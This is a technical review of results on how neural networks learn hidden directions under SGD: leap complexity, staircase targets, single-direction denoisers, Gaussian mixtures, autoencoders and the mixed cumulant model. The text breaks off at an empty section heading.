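| ±1 | z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d |
| ±1 | z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ |
| ±1 | z₁ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 6 | 6 | d⁵ |
| ±1 | z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | d³ |
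| Gaussian | h₂(z₁) + h₂(z₂) + h₃(z₁)h₈(z₂) | 2, 2, 0 | 2 | d |

The third and fourth targets differ only by the term z₁z₂z₃. Adding it gives the network more to learn, but lowers the conjectured complexity from d⁵ to d³ because the network no longer has to find six coordinates at once. In the last example, the term of degree 11 doesn't raise the power of d, because the network has already found both of its coordinates by learning the two easier terms.

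The conjecture also matches the plateau lengths in the 100-coordinate run at the start of this report, where the terms after z₁ add 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. That run trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together, with one constant step size and without the projections that the proofs use.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a five-layer network on z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂⋯z₆ with d = 50, 100, 200 and 400 coordinates. The plateaus became more pronounced as d grew, which agrees with the conjecture but does not measure the exponent.

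### The conjecture and the proof

The conjecture covers ordinary online SGD on fully connected networks of any fixed depth, and any target that depends on a fixed number of coordinates, apart from exceptional choices of coefficients. It states that the number of steps is both sufficient and necessary. The theorem covers much less:

- The network has two layers and a smooth activation function.
- The inputs are Gaussian, and the hidden directions lie along the coordinate axes.
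- The target is nested, so each term is the previous term multiplied by Hermite polynomials in new coordinates. Every leap is at least 2.
- Training adjusts the first layer while the second stays frozen at tiny values, then adjusts the second layer.
- After every step on the first layer, a projection keeps its weights bounded.

Freezing the second layer at tiny weights makes the analysis possible, because the neurons then barely affect each other. But it also keeps the error from falling when the first layer finds the right coordinates, so the first layer's weights would keep growing without the projection.

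Under these conditions, Abbe and colleagues proved that the first layer finds all the relevant coordinates in about d^(L−1) steps, where L is the leap. Their proof that the second layer can then fit the whole target covers only nested products without higher Hermite polynomials, such as z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and requires a suitable activation function.

The theorem gives the right total but not the right length for each plateau. The largest leap forces a step size η of about d^(−L/2). With that step size, a smaller leap ℓ takes about

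d^((ℓ−2)/2)/η = d^((ℓ+L)/2 − 1) steps.

In the proof with a constant step size, if a leap of 2 precedes a leap of 4, the first plateau lasts about d² steps instead of d. A version with changing step sizes gives the shorter time of d^(ℓ−1) for a leap of size ℓ, but only if the leaps increase in size. Real networks seem to achieve the shorter times with a constant step size, and nobody has explained how.

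The evidence that the steps are necessary is also incomplete, because it concerns algorithms that learn only from noisy averages of the label multiplied by functions of the input, while online SGD uses individual samples. For the algorithms that use averages, Abbe and colleagues proved a lower bound of about d^leap queries for ±1 inputs and d^(leap/2) for Gaussian inputs. The first bound equals the conjectured computing time of SGD for leaps of at least 2, since each SGD step takes about d operations.

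The leap accounts only for the difficulty of finding the coordinates, but fitting the function once they are found may also be hard. A two-layer network with 1,000 neurons, trained on the Gaussian target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ with d = 50, found the three coordinates quickly but then had difficulty fitting the function. A five-layer network fitted it faster.

### Gaussian targets and the choice of axes

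Gaussian inputs look the same in every direction, so a network with a random start has no preferred axes. The leap does depend on the axes. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, give two targets that differ by one sign:

z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂²  and  z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂².

Both have leap 1 in these coordinates. But let us rotate the axes to u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The targets become

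√2u₁ + 2u₁u₂  and  √2u₁ + u₁² + u₂².

In both cases the network finds u₁ from the linear term. Once u₁ is known, the first target is linear in u₂ with slope 2u₁, so u₂ becomes easy to find. In the second target u₂ appears only as a square, so knowing u₁ does not help, and the target has leap 2 in the rotated axes.

For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues propose using the largest leap over all rotations of the coordinates. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ is a merged staircase on ±1 inputs, but it has leap 2 by this measure. In the rotated coordinates u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, it becomes √2u₁ + (u₁² − u₂²)/2, where u₂ appears only as a square.

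Dandi and colleagues study a few very large steps, each with a fresh batch of samples. If the first non-constant Hermite term of the target has order ℓ, a single step needs a batch of about dˡ samples to find any hidden direction. This is d times the dˡ⁻¹ samples that online SGD needs for ℓ ≥ 3, but many computers can process the batch in parallel.

With several steps, batches of order d are enough to find all the directions of a staircase target. The first step finds one direction, and each later step finds the directions that have become linear given the ones already found. Two steps find both directions of the first target above, but no fixed number of steps with such batches finds u₂ in the second. The theorem assumes that the target and the activation function are polynomials.

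Finding one direction can also help the network fit terms that contain directions it has not found. In experiments with d = 256, Dandi and colleagues took one large step on the first layer and then fitted the second. For z₁ + z₁z₂, the error fell well below that of a network with a random first layer, even though the step had found only z₁. Given z₁, the rest of the target is a linear function of z₂, which random neurons can fit. For z₁ + z₂z₃, one step gave no such advantage.

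### Saddle to saddle with several directions

Bietti, Bruna and Pillaud-Vivien (2023), in *On Learning Gaussian Multi-index Models with Gradient Flow*, removed the restriction to nested targets by simplifying the training. They train with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent on the average loss as the steps become infinitely small, and assume that the model refits its function of the projected inputs perfectly at every moment, as if the second layer trained infinitely fast.

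They proved that this loss has no bad local minima, so gradient flow from a random start reaches the best solution. On the way, it passes near a series of saddles. For typical targets, the model at each saddle has fully learned some hidden directions and has not learned the others at all. Leaving a saddle takes about dˢ⁻¹ units of time, where s is the size of the next leap.

The exponent matches the conjecture for online SGD, but it has a different cause. Take a single direction whose first Hermite term has order s. If the model already knows the target's shape, the loss falls in proportion to mˢ, where m is the overlap. Here the model has to fit the shape through a projection that is still almost blind, so the fitted function is itself proportional to mˢ. The loss then falls in proportion to m²ˢ, and

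dm/dt = m²ˢ⁻¹,  m(0) = 1/√d.

For s ≥ 2 this gives a time of about dˢ⁻¹ without gradient noise. In online SGD with a known shape, the same power of d comes from the small steps that noise requires. The theorem therefore supports the predicted order of the plateaus for general Gaussian targets but does not establish how many samples are needed. An informal calculation by Bietti and colleagues gives about dˢ samples for the early phase.

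Fixing the target's known function in advance and learning only its directions can make training fail. When the target depends on one direction, training succeeds from at least half of random starts. For several directions, Bietti and colleagues found targets for which gradient flow with the fixed function gets stuck in a bad local optimum with high probability. Learning the function along with the directions avoids these optima.

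### Many directions related by symmetry

A target can also have many equally difficult directions, with no easy one to start from. Earlier work found that when these directions are nearly perpendicular, the resources needed to learn them grow in proportion to their number. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo et al., 2026) shows that a network can avoid this growth if the directions are shifted copies of one another, like the same pattern at different places in an image.

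Their target is a sum over r such copies, where r grows more slowly than √d and the information exponent p is at least 3. They train with projected online SGD. An ordinary network needs about r·dᵖ⁻¹ samples to find one of the directions, while a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, needs about dᵖ⁻¹. With d = 10,000, r = 10 and p = 3, that is a billion samples for the ordinary network and a hundred million for the convolutional one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

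Training the ordinary network on all r shifts of every sample reduces the number of samples needed just as much, although each step takes more computation. Using all the shifts averages out part of the gradient noise without changing the average loss, so training can take larger steps. In each case, the starting weights happen to overlap slightly more with one of the r copies, and training amplifies this lead while the other overlaps stay small.

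The symmetry saves a factor of r but doesn't change the power dᵖ⁻¹. Adding a linear term along one of the hidden directions would lower the power of d.

### One direction, learned component by component

Stairs can appear even when the target has only one hidden direction and a linear term that makes it easy to find. The network still has to learn the shape of the function along that direction. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) studies this case in a very wide network whose two layers are trained together. The second layer learns 1/ε times as fast as the first, where ε is small.

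Each neuron has an output weight a and an overlap s with the hidden direction. Let φₖ and σₖ be the k-th Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation function. The network has learned the k-th component when

σₖ · average(a sᵏ) = φₖ,

where the average runs over all neurons. At the start the overlaps are almost zero, so the higher components are the faintest.

Berthier and colleagues propose that the network learns the components in order of degree: the linear one after a time of about √ε log(1/ε), the quadratic one after about ε^(1/4), the cubic one after about ε^(1/6), and the one of degree k after about ε^(1/(2k)). If ε = 0.000001, these times are roughly 0.001 for the linear component, 0.03 for the quadratic and 0.1 for the cubic, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

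We can recover these times by assuming that only the k-th component drives training. Then a grows at a rate of sᵏ/ε and s at a rate of a·sᵏ⁻¹. Dividing one rate by the other shows that a stays close to s/√ε once both have grown, so

ds/dt = sᵏ/√ε.

For k = 1 this is exponential growth and takes a time of about √ε log(1/ε). It ends when a·s is of order one, so s is then about ε^(1/4). For k = 2, growth from that value takes about √ε/ε^(1/4) = ε^(1/4). The same argument gives a time of about ε^(1/6) for the cubic component.

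These plateaus depend on ε, not d. For fixed ε, Berthier and colleagues conclude that order d samples are enough to learn every component in the sequence, while a network whose first layer barely moves needs about dᵏ samples to learn the k-th. The order can fail if some coefficients are zero. A network whose activation function lacks the k-th component can never learn that component. The sequence also fails if the target lacks both a constant and a linear part, because the linear term starts moving the overlaps away from zero.

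Berthier and colleagues proved only special cases and supported the rest with simulations and non-rigorous calculations. In July 2026, Gerbelot and Mourrat proved in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the network learns the constant and linear components within the predicted times, including their constant factors. The constant component takes about ε log(1/ε)/σ₀², and the linear component takes about √ε log(1/ε)/(4σ₁φ₁).

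Gerbelot and Mourrat found that the earlier calculation is inadequate for the quadratic component because, like the rough derivation above, it ignores the components the network has already learned. The network has to keep the averages of a and a·s at their learned values while the average of a·s² grows. In simulations with ε = 0.00001 and 0.000001, the simplified equations predicted rapid growth much too early. In the equations that include the earlier components, a small fraction of neurons grow very large, and the rest change in a way that preserves the learned averages. Gerbelot and Mourrat derived equations for the start of this process but could not solve them, so how long the network takes to learn the quadratic component remains unproved.

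All these results describe networks with infinite width and infinite input dimension. The known error bounds extend them to finite networks only if the width and input dimension grow exponentially with 1/ε. A small ε separates the stairs clearly but makes these bounds harder to apply to networks of realistic size.

### A simpler equation for the loss curve

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, take a less rigorous approach. They replace the neurons' separate nonlinearities with a fixed list of all products of the first layer's outputs. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, training then reduces to gradient descent on

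½(1 − c₁a₁b₁)² + ½(1 − c₂a₁a₂b₂)².

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how strongly the first layer passes on the two coordinates, and b₁ and b₂ are the output weights of the two terms. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the activation function and the variances of the inputs. Since a₁ appears in both brackets, learning z₁ helps the network learn z₁z₂ faster.

Turnbull and colleagues compared the equation with two-layer networks trained on Gaussian data whose variance differs between coordinates. For staircases with up to three terms, the networks' losses dropped at roughly the predicted times. The equation also predicts that z₁z₂ takes √2 times as many steps to learn as h₂(z₁) when the coordinates have equal variance, which matched the experiments.

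The equation was not derived from the network through controlled approximations, so its accuracy is an experimental finding. The equation also cannot describe neurons that specialise in different coordinates. Its predicted loss was still close to the measured loss on z₁ + z₁z₂, where the neurons clearly specialised, but its predictions were less accurate for targets where specialisation matters more.

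## A denoiser with one trainable direction

Bardone and colleagues studied a very small nonlinear denoiser with a single trainable, unit-length weight vector w. They showed that the theorems on one hidden direction also apply here, with the Hermite coefficients of the data replacing those of the target function.

### The noise, the score and the loss

A point x that gradually picks up noise follows the equation

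dx = −x dt + √2 dW,

where dW stands for fresh Gaussian noise at every instant. The first term shrinks x and the second spreads it out. After a time t, this gives the mixture of data and noise introduced earlier,

x = e⁻ᵗx₀ + √Δ z, with Δ = 1 − e⁻²ᵗ.

A coordinate with variance 1 keeps that variance at every t, because e⁻²ᵗ + Δ = 1.

To turn noise back into data, a diffusion model needs the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density. It points towards regions where noisy data are more common. Tweedie's formula expresses the score as an average:

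score(x) = −(x − e⁻ᵗE[x₀ | x])/Δ = −E[z | x]/√Δ.

Here E[x₀ | x] is the average of the clean points that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is given x. Estimating the score is therefore the same as predicting the noise, up to the factor −1/√Δ.

We usually can't compute these averages, because we don't know the distribution of the clean data. But we can train a denoiser S on the loss

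L = ½ E‖S(x) + z/√Δ‖²,

which needs only clean samples and random noise. The best prediction under a squared error is the average of the quantity to be predicted, given the input. The function with the lowest loss is therefore −E[z | x]/√Δ, the score.

If the clean data are standard Gaussian, so are the noisy data, and the score is exactly −x. Bardone and colleagues start from this case and add a correction along one direction:

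S(x) = −x − σ(w·x) w.

The activation σ is fixed in advance, and training changes only w. The −x term is a skip connection, which carries the input straight to the output. Bardone and colleagues fixed its strength at 1. They also considered training the strength, and found that near w = 0 training pulls it towards 1.

### The gradient

Let y = w·x. Expanding the square in the loss, with w at length one, leaves three terms that depend on w:

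½σ(y)² + yσ(y) − σ(y)(w·z)/√Δ.

The last term contains the noise z, and Stein's lemma removes it. For a standard Gaussian variable z, the lemma states that E[z g(z)] = E[g′(z)]. Since y contains w·z multiplied by √Δ, differentiating σ(y) with respect to w·z gives √Δ σ′(y), so

E[σ(y)(w·z)]/√Δ = E[σ′(y)].

The average loss becomes

C + E[½σ(y)² + yσ(y) − σ′(y)],

where C doesn't depend on w. We now differentiate with respect to w and remove the part of the gradient along w, as projected SGD does. The result for one noisy sample is

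G = −F(y)(x − yw),

F(y) = σ″(y) − σ(y)σ′(y) − σ(y) − yσ′(y).

Bardone and colleagues call F the effective nonlinearity. They obtain it by differentiating and then applying Stein's lemma, a method taken from *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians Using the DDPM Objective* (Shah, Chen and Klivans, 2023). Each step adds (δ/d)F(y)(x − yw) to w before rescaling, so w moves towards x when F(y) > 0 and away from x when F(y) < 0.

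This update has the same average as the gradient of the squared error for one data point and one draw of noise, so the two give the same drift. They can differ on a single draw because Stein's lemma holds only on average over the noise.

### Which part of σ finds which statistic

Three of the four terms in F are linear in σ, and they act on Hermite polynomials in a simple way. Every Hermite polynomial satisfies hₖ″ − yhₖ′ = −khₖ, so

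hₖ″ − yhₖ′ − hₖ = −(k + 1)hₖ.

For example, for h₃ = y³ − 3y, the left side is 6y − (3y³ − 3y) − (y³ − 3y) = −4y³ + 12y, which is −4h₃. When σ is small, the remaining term σσ′ is negligible, so F contains the same Hermite orders as σ, with the coefficient of order k multiplied by −(k + 1).

The loss raises the order of each component hₖ of σ by one, because the terms yσ − σ′ turn hₖ into yhₖ − hₖ′ = hₖ₊₁. The linear part of σ therefore adds an h₂ term, whose average depends on the variance of the data along w. The cubic part h₃ adds an h₄ term, whose average measures the fourth cumulant if the data along w have mean zero and variance one. In general, the part of σ with order k − 1 makes the loss depend on the statistic of order k.

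To calculate the drift, suppose the noisy data are standard Gaussian except along a hidden direction v. Let aₖ = E[hₖ(v·x)] be their k-th Hermite coefficient along v, and let bₖ be the k-th Hermite coefficient of F. If σ is not small, the term σσ′ contributes too, and the full formula is

bₖ₋₁ = −k E[σhₖ₋₁] − ½E[σ²hₖ],

where the averages are over a standard Gaussian y.

We can replace an average over the noisy data by an average over standard Gaussian inputs, weighted by the likelihood ratio. This is the density of the noisy data divided by the standard Gaussian density, and its Hermite expansion is Σ aₖhₖ(v·x)/k!. Stein's lemma and the rule for Hermite polynomials along two directions then give the drift of the overlap m = w·v, per unit of δ/d:

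(1 − m²) Σₖ aₖbₖ₋₁mᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!.

The diffusion information exponent is the smallest k for which aₖ and bₖ₋₁ are both non-zero. It depends on both the denoiser and the data, just as the exponent for labelled data depends on both the target and the network's activation. Near the start, the drift increases a positive overlap if aₖbₖ₋₁ is positive and reduces it if the product is negative.

### The two propositions

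The sample thresholds of Ben Arous and colleagues also hold here with this exponent. Proposition 4.3 of Bardone and colleagues, the positive result, keeps the two earlier assumptions, that the average loss falls steadily and that gradient noise is limited. It also assumes that the noisy data are sub-Gaussian along v, meaning extreme values are at most about as common as for a Gaussian. With a suitable step size, projected SGD then reaches an overlap that tends to 1 in absolute value if the number of samples is much larger than d for k = 1, or than dᵏ⁻¹ log² d for k ≥ 2.

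Proposition 4.4 gives the matching negative result for the same step sizes as the earlier failure theorem. As printed, it reuses the positive result's thresholds, including their extra logarithms. The theorem it relies on has lower thresholds for failure, so the logarithmic gap between proven failure and proven success remains for k ≥ 2.

Bardone and colleagues verify the assumptions on the gradient, because the original proofs use nothing else. The above formula for the average loss leads to the same conclusion, because with one hidden direction the loss depends on w only through m.

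### A covariance spike

Let the clean data have variance 1 + β along v and variance 1 in every other direction. Noise reduces the excess variance to βe⁻²ᵗ, so a₂ = βe⁻²ᵗ. With the linear activation σ(y) = −y, the four terms of F are

F(y) = 0 − y + y + y = y.

Hence b₁ = 1, and near the start the drift is

βe⁻²ᵗm.

The exponent is k = 2, and a little more than d log d samples are enough. Since F is linear, the denoiser uses only the covariance and performs a form of principal component analysis (PCA).

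With σ(y) = −y, S has no component along w, which is correct only for a spike of infinite variance. For a Gaussian spike of finite strength, the correct slope is −βe⁻²ᵗ/(1 + βe⁻²ᵗ), which lies between −1 and 0. For a general slope s, the formula gives F(y) = −s(s + 2)y, so any slope between −2 and 0 produces a drift towards v with the same exponent, while a positive slope produces a drift away from v.

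### A ±1 spike

Now let the clean data be +1 or −1 along v with equal probability, and standard Gaussian in every other direction. This is the ±1 variable from before, whose first non-zero Hermite coefficient is the fourth. To find it after noising, let a = e⁻²ᵗ. Then

E[(v·x)⁴] = a² + 6a(1 − a) + 3(1 − a)² = 3 − 2a²,

and therefore

a₄ = (3 − 2a²) − 6 + 3 = −2e⁻⁴ᵗ.

An appendix of the paper gives e⁻⁴ᵗ − 3e⁻²ᵗ instead. Both expressions equal −2 without noise, but the appendix's version shrinks far too slowly. At t = 1 it is about −0.39, while the correct value is about −0.04. The exponent is 4 in either case.

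Take a small cubic activation σ = s·h₃ with s > 0. Then F is approximately −4s·h₃, and since the average of h₃² is 6, its third coefficient is b₃ = −24s. The drift near the start is

(−2e⁻⁴ᵗ)(−24s)m³/3! = 8s e⁻⁴ᵗm³.

So k = 4, and projected SGD needs about d³ samples.

Training with a linear σ can never find this spike. F is then linear too, so b₃ and all higher coefficients vanish. Since a₂ is also zero, the drift is zero at every overlap, however many samples we use. A single ReLU unit, σ(y) = max(y, 0), fails as well. Symmetric data have only even coefficients aₖ, which multiply the odd coefficients of F. For a ReLU, the odd part of F is −3y/2, which is linear, so the drift is again zero.

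Bardone and colleagues also allow two clusters at ±√β, each with variance 1 − β, so the total variance along v stays at 1. The ±1 spike is the case β = 1. The fourth coefficient is then −2β²e⁻⁴ᵗ in general, so halving β divides the signal by four without changing the exponent.

### The matched activation

For the ±1 spike, we can calculate the best possible activation. If y = v·x is the noisy value along v, the odds that the clean value was +1 rather than −1 are exp(2e⁻ᵗy/Δ), so the average clean value is tanh(e⁻ᵗy/Δ). By Tweedie's formula, the score along v is

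−(y − e⁻ᵗ tanh(e⁻ᵗy/Δ))/Δ.

Setting this equal to −y − σ(y) gives

σ*(y) = (e⁻ᵗ/Δ)(e⁻ᵗy − tanh(e⁻ᵗy/Δ)).

With this activation and w = v, the denoiser is exactly the score, and no other function has a lower loss. Compared with the plain denoiser −x, it pulls points near the middle towards zero less strongly and points far out more strongly, which is the right correction for data concentrated in two clusters.

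In the main text, Bardone and colleagues print σ* with an additional minus sign. Their own derivation in the appendix has the sign given here, and the limit of strong noise confirms it. When e⁻ᵗ is small, expanding the hyperbolic tangent gives

σ*(y) ≈ (e⁻⁴ᵗ/3) h₃(y).

This is the small cubic activation from above with s = e⁻⁴ᵗ/3, so the drift is (8/3)e⁻⁸ᵗm³, which moves w towards v. If s had the opposite sign, the drift would be negative and training would push w back towards zero overlap. Bardone and colleagues report that projected SGD reached weak recovery in about d³ samples in simulations with the matched activation.

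Knowing the correct activation in advance thus doesn't shorten the search to fewer powers of d. It doesn't help the loss at first, either. In the limit of strong noise, the loss compared with that of the plain denoiser −x is

(e⁻⁸ᵗ/3)(1 − 2m⁴).

At a random start this is positive, because a correction in the wrong direction only adds errors. The denoiser is better than −x only when the overlap exceeds about 0.84. One reason to keep the length of w fixed is that training could otherwise lower the loss early on by shrinking w.

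### Noise hides higher orders faster

The factors e⁻²ᵗ and e⁻⁴ᵗ are examples of a general rule. If we average over the noise z, then

E[hₖ(e⁻ᵗu + √Δ z)] = e⁻ᵏᵗhₖ(u)

for any clean value u. Noise therefore multiplies the k-th Hermite coefficient by e⁻ᵏᵗ. When the remaining data weight e⁻ᵗ is one half, the excess variance falls to a quarter of its original value and the fourth cumulant to a sixteenth.

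The effect on the number of samples is larger. In the balance between drift and gradient noise, a drift that is c times as strong allows a step about c times as large, and each step then contributes c times as much signal relative to its size. The number of samples therefore scales as 1/c². With a fixed activation and a step size tuned to each noise level, we get roughly the following costs:

| Data weight e⁻ᵗ | Excess variance for β = 1 | Fourth coefficient of the ±1 spike | Samples for the covariance spike, relative to no noise | Samples for the ±1 spike, relative to no noise |
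|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.82 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.0032 | 625 | 390,000 |

If t stays fixed as d grows, these factors are constant and don't change the powers of d. For a given d, however, the factors can be large. Heavily noised samples carry almost no usable information about the fourth cumulant, even when the covariance can still be estimated from them.

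### Two Gaussian clusters

Shah and colleagues had earlier proved that gradient descent on the denoising loss can learn mixtures of Gaussians. Their simplest data consist of two equally large clusters centred at μ* and −μ*, each with variance 1 in every direction. The score of the noisy data is

tanh(μₜ*·x) μₜ* − x, with μₜ* = e⁻ᵗμ*.

They therefore train a denoiser of the form tanh(μ·x)μ − x. If r is the length of μ, this is the denoiser of Bardone and colleagues with σ(y) = −r tanh(ry), except that training also changes r.

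These clusters resemble the ±1 spike but are easier to find. Each cluster keeps its full width, so the variance along μ* is 1 + ‖μ*‖². The direction is therefore visible in the covariance, and the exponent is 2. In the ±1 spike, the clusters are narrow enough to keep the total variance at 1, which removes this second-order signal and raises the exponent to 4.

Shah and colleagues train in two stages. The first uses strong noise, with t of order log d. Both μₜ* and the trained vector are then short, so the hyperbolic tangent is nearly linear and the negative gradient is approximately

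2(μₜ*·μ) μₜ* − a multiple of μ.

The first term turns μ towards the true direction, and the second changes only its length. Repeating the step amounts to power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. A random start is enough for this stage.

The proof for the first stage bounds the angle between μ and μ*, but not the distance between them. The second stage therefore starts from the result of the first and uses a constant noise level. Its gradient steps closely follow expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard algorithm for fitting Gaussian mixtures, which estimates which cluster each point came from and then recalculates the centres. Since μ already points in roughly the same direction as μ*, each step shrinks the distance between them by a constant factor.

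If ‖μ*‖ is at least a certain constant, the two stages find μ* to within ε using a number of samples polynomial in d and proportional to 1/ε². If the distance between the clusters instead shrinks like a power of 1/d, Shah and colleagues use only strong noise. They estimate the length of μ* from the average squared length of the samples and keep μ within that radius. The number of samples in this proof grows as 1/ε⁸.

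The result for K clusters assumes that training starts near the true centres, so it does not cover the search from a random start. It also assumes that the centres are at least a constant times √log(min(K, d)) apart.

Shah and colleagues recover the position of the centres as well as their direction, but their proof of the first stage estimates the gradient from at least order d⁴ samples. When the separation and noise level are constant, Proposition 4.3 guarantees only the direction, but does so after slightly more than d log² d samples, using the linear activation. The proposition also covers fourth-order signals, which this mixture problem doesn't need.

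### Several hidden units and a number of samples proportional to d

*A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) follows a denoiser through training and then through the generation of new samples. The network has a fixed number of hidden units, uses the same weights for input and output, and has a skip connection of trainable strength. It extends a model that Cui and Zdeborová (2023) used in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders* to calculate the denoising error on Gaussian mixtures.

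The data are also Gaussian mixtures, but the clusters can have different covariances and their centres can lie on a low-dimensional curved surface. Cui and colleagues train with online SGD on a number of samples proportional to d. In the limit of large d, the random fluctuations average out, and a closed set of differential equations describes the overlaps of the weights with each other, with the cluster centres and with the directions of large variance. For a mixture of three Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, the equations closely match simulations.

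One experiment trained a network with two hidden units on Gaussian data with the same covariance as images of handwritten sevens. Up to a rescaled training time of about 1.5, the generated data spread along the direction of largest variance. After about 1.8, they also spread along the second direction, and features such as the horizontal bar of the seven appeared in the images. Both directions belong to the covariance, so the experiment shows a network learning strong features before weak ones, not second-order statistics before fourth-order ones.

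The equations also show that the generated data varied much less than the training data because the skip connection was too weak. Let Λ be the variance within the clusters, averaged over all directions. In the experiment with sevens, the network trained at a single noise level with equal weights on data and noise, and the formula for the skip connection's final strength reduces to 2Λ/(1 + Λ). This equals 1 when Λ = 1 but only 0.18 when Λ = 0.1. Image data typically have a few directions of large variance and many of small variance, so Λ is small. When Cui and colleagues trained a second model on the output of the first, the variance shrank further and the remaining structure disappeared.

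A number of samples proportional to d is enough to study how a network learns once it has some overlap with the hidden directions, but too small for the long searches needed at higher exponents. By Proposition 4.4, the single-unit denoiser would not find a ±1 spike with that many samples. The model of Bardone and colleagues is much simpler and gives no formula for the generated images, but it covers these searches.

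### Autoencoders and structure that PCA misses

An autoencoder receives clean data and tries to reproduce them after passing them through a small number of hidden units. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, analyse the version with one unit, whose output is wσ(w·x). With w at length one, its average loss is

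C + E[σ(y)² − 2yσ(y)].

Doubling the denoiser's loss and replacing σ by −σ gives the same expression plus 2σ′(y), a term that comes from predicting the noise. Without this term, one part of σ can respond to more than one order of statistics. For example, yh₃ = h₄ + 3h₂, so the cubic part of an autoencoder's activation responds to both the covariance and the fourth-order statistic.

The data contain a direction u with excess variance and a direction v with variance 1. The latent variables λ and ν, which are uncorrelated but dependent, set how far each sample lies along u and v. In the main example, λ is standard Gaussian, and ν is −√2 when λ is close to zero and +√2 otherwise, with a cutoff that makes both values equally likely. The product λν averages to zero, so v doesn't stand out in the covariance and PCA can't find it. But λ²ν has a non-zero average, because samples far out along u in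 either direction tend to lie on the positive side of v.

Conde Mendes and colleagues define the correlation exponent as the smallest power p for which E[λᵖν] is not zero, which is 2 in this example. They prove how the overlaps grow when training follows the average gradient. The overlap with u grows exponentially, as for any covariance spike. Once it has grown, it pushes w towards v with a force proportional to its square if p = 2, or to its cube if p = 3. Both overlaps therefore reach a fixed size after a time of order log d, provided the activation contains the right orders:

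| Activation σ(y) | What matters in σ² − 2yσ | Finds u | Finds v if p = 2 | Finds v if p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | only the second order | yes | no | no |
| y² | second order has the wrong sign | no | no | no |
| ReLU | no fourth order | yes | yes | can fail |
| tanh | no third order | yes | can fail | yes |
| sigmoid, ELU, Swish, GELU | third and fourth orders present | yes | yes | yes |

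The theorem applies to the non-smooth activations in the table only after smoothing. Conde Mendes and colleagues expect online SGD to need about d log d samples in the successful cases. They get this estimate by multiplying the training time by d and do not prove it.

They also studied training on a fixed dataset. In simulations with d = 2,000 and p = 2, autoencoders with ReLU, ELU and several other activations found both directions from a number of samples proportional to d. The linear and tanh autoencoders found only u, as the theorem predicts, but the linear one needed fewer samples to find it than any of the nonlinear ones.

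The linear autoencoder also had the lowest reconstruction error on new data, even though it missed v. An autoencoder with one unit can only output points on the line through w, and the closest of these to x is the linear projection of x. So for any given w, a nonlinear activation cannot reduce the error. Conde Mendes and colleagues tested what the autoencoders had learned by using w to predict which side of v each sample lay on. The linear autoencoder did no better than chance, while the nonlinear ones that had found v made substantially fewer mistakes. With enough samples, ReLU classified better than ELU despite its higher reconstruction error.

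Denoising changes this relation between the loss and what the network has learned. The score achieves the lowest denoising loss, and it is nonlinear for non-Gaussian data. A denoiser with the matched activation that has found a ±1 spike therefore has a lower loss than any linear denoiser.

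## Two hidden directions: covariance first, fourth-order structure later

A denoiser trained by projected SGD needs about d³ samples to find a cumulant spike on its own. For a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about a billion samples, yet networks trained on such images begin to use non-Gaussian structure much sooner. Bardone and Goldt looked for the reason in how real data combine statistics of different orders. In their mixed cumulant model, which contains a covariance spike u and a cumulant spike v, we can work out when finding u helps a network find v.

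### The mixed cumulant model

The original version is a classification task. Half of the inputs are standard Gaussian noise. The other half combine Gaussian noise z with two random numbers, the latent variables λ and ν:

x = √β_u λu + S(√β_v νv + z).

Here λ is standard Gaussian and ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first term raises the variance along u to 1 + β_u. The term with ν splits the data along v into two clusters, and the matrix S shrinks the data along v by a factor of √(1 + β_v), which brings the variance there back to 1. With β_v = 10, the clusters are centered at ±0.95 and each has a variance of 0.09. The fourth cumulant along v is −2q², where q = β_v/(1 + β_v), or −1.65 in this case. The full model also shifts the mean along a third direction, which the simulations include but the theorems omit.

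The cumulant spike comes from *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely and Bardone, 2023), which studied it without a covariance spike. In the paper's experiments, two-layer networks learned to tell such data from pure noise with about d² samples. Random features, a method that trains only the output weights on top of a random first layer, did no better than guessing with the same number of samples. Under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, a wide class of efficient algorithms also needs about d² samples. Better training alone is therefore unlikely to reduce the number of samples needed to learn an isolated cumulant spike to order d.

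Bardone and colleagues adapted the model to denoising. There are no classes, and every clean data point has the form

x₀ = √β_u λu + √β_v νv + z,

where z has variance 1 − β_v along v and 1 in every other direction. In this version β_v lies between 0 and 1 and plays the role of q. For images, they suggest thinking of u as a broad pattern of light and dark, and of v as a small filter that responds to local detail.

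In both versions, λ and ν can be independent or correlated. Let r = E[λν] be their correlation. For example, if ν is the sign of λ, then r is about 0.80. This correlation doesn't change the distribution of the data along u alone or along v alone, but a sample with positive λ now always belongs to the positive cluster along v.

### How the two overlaps grow

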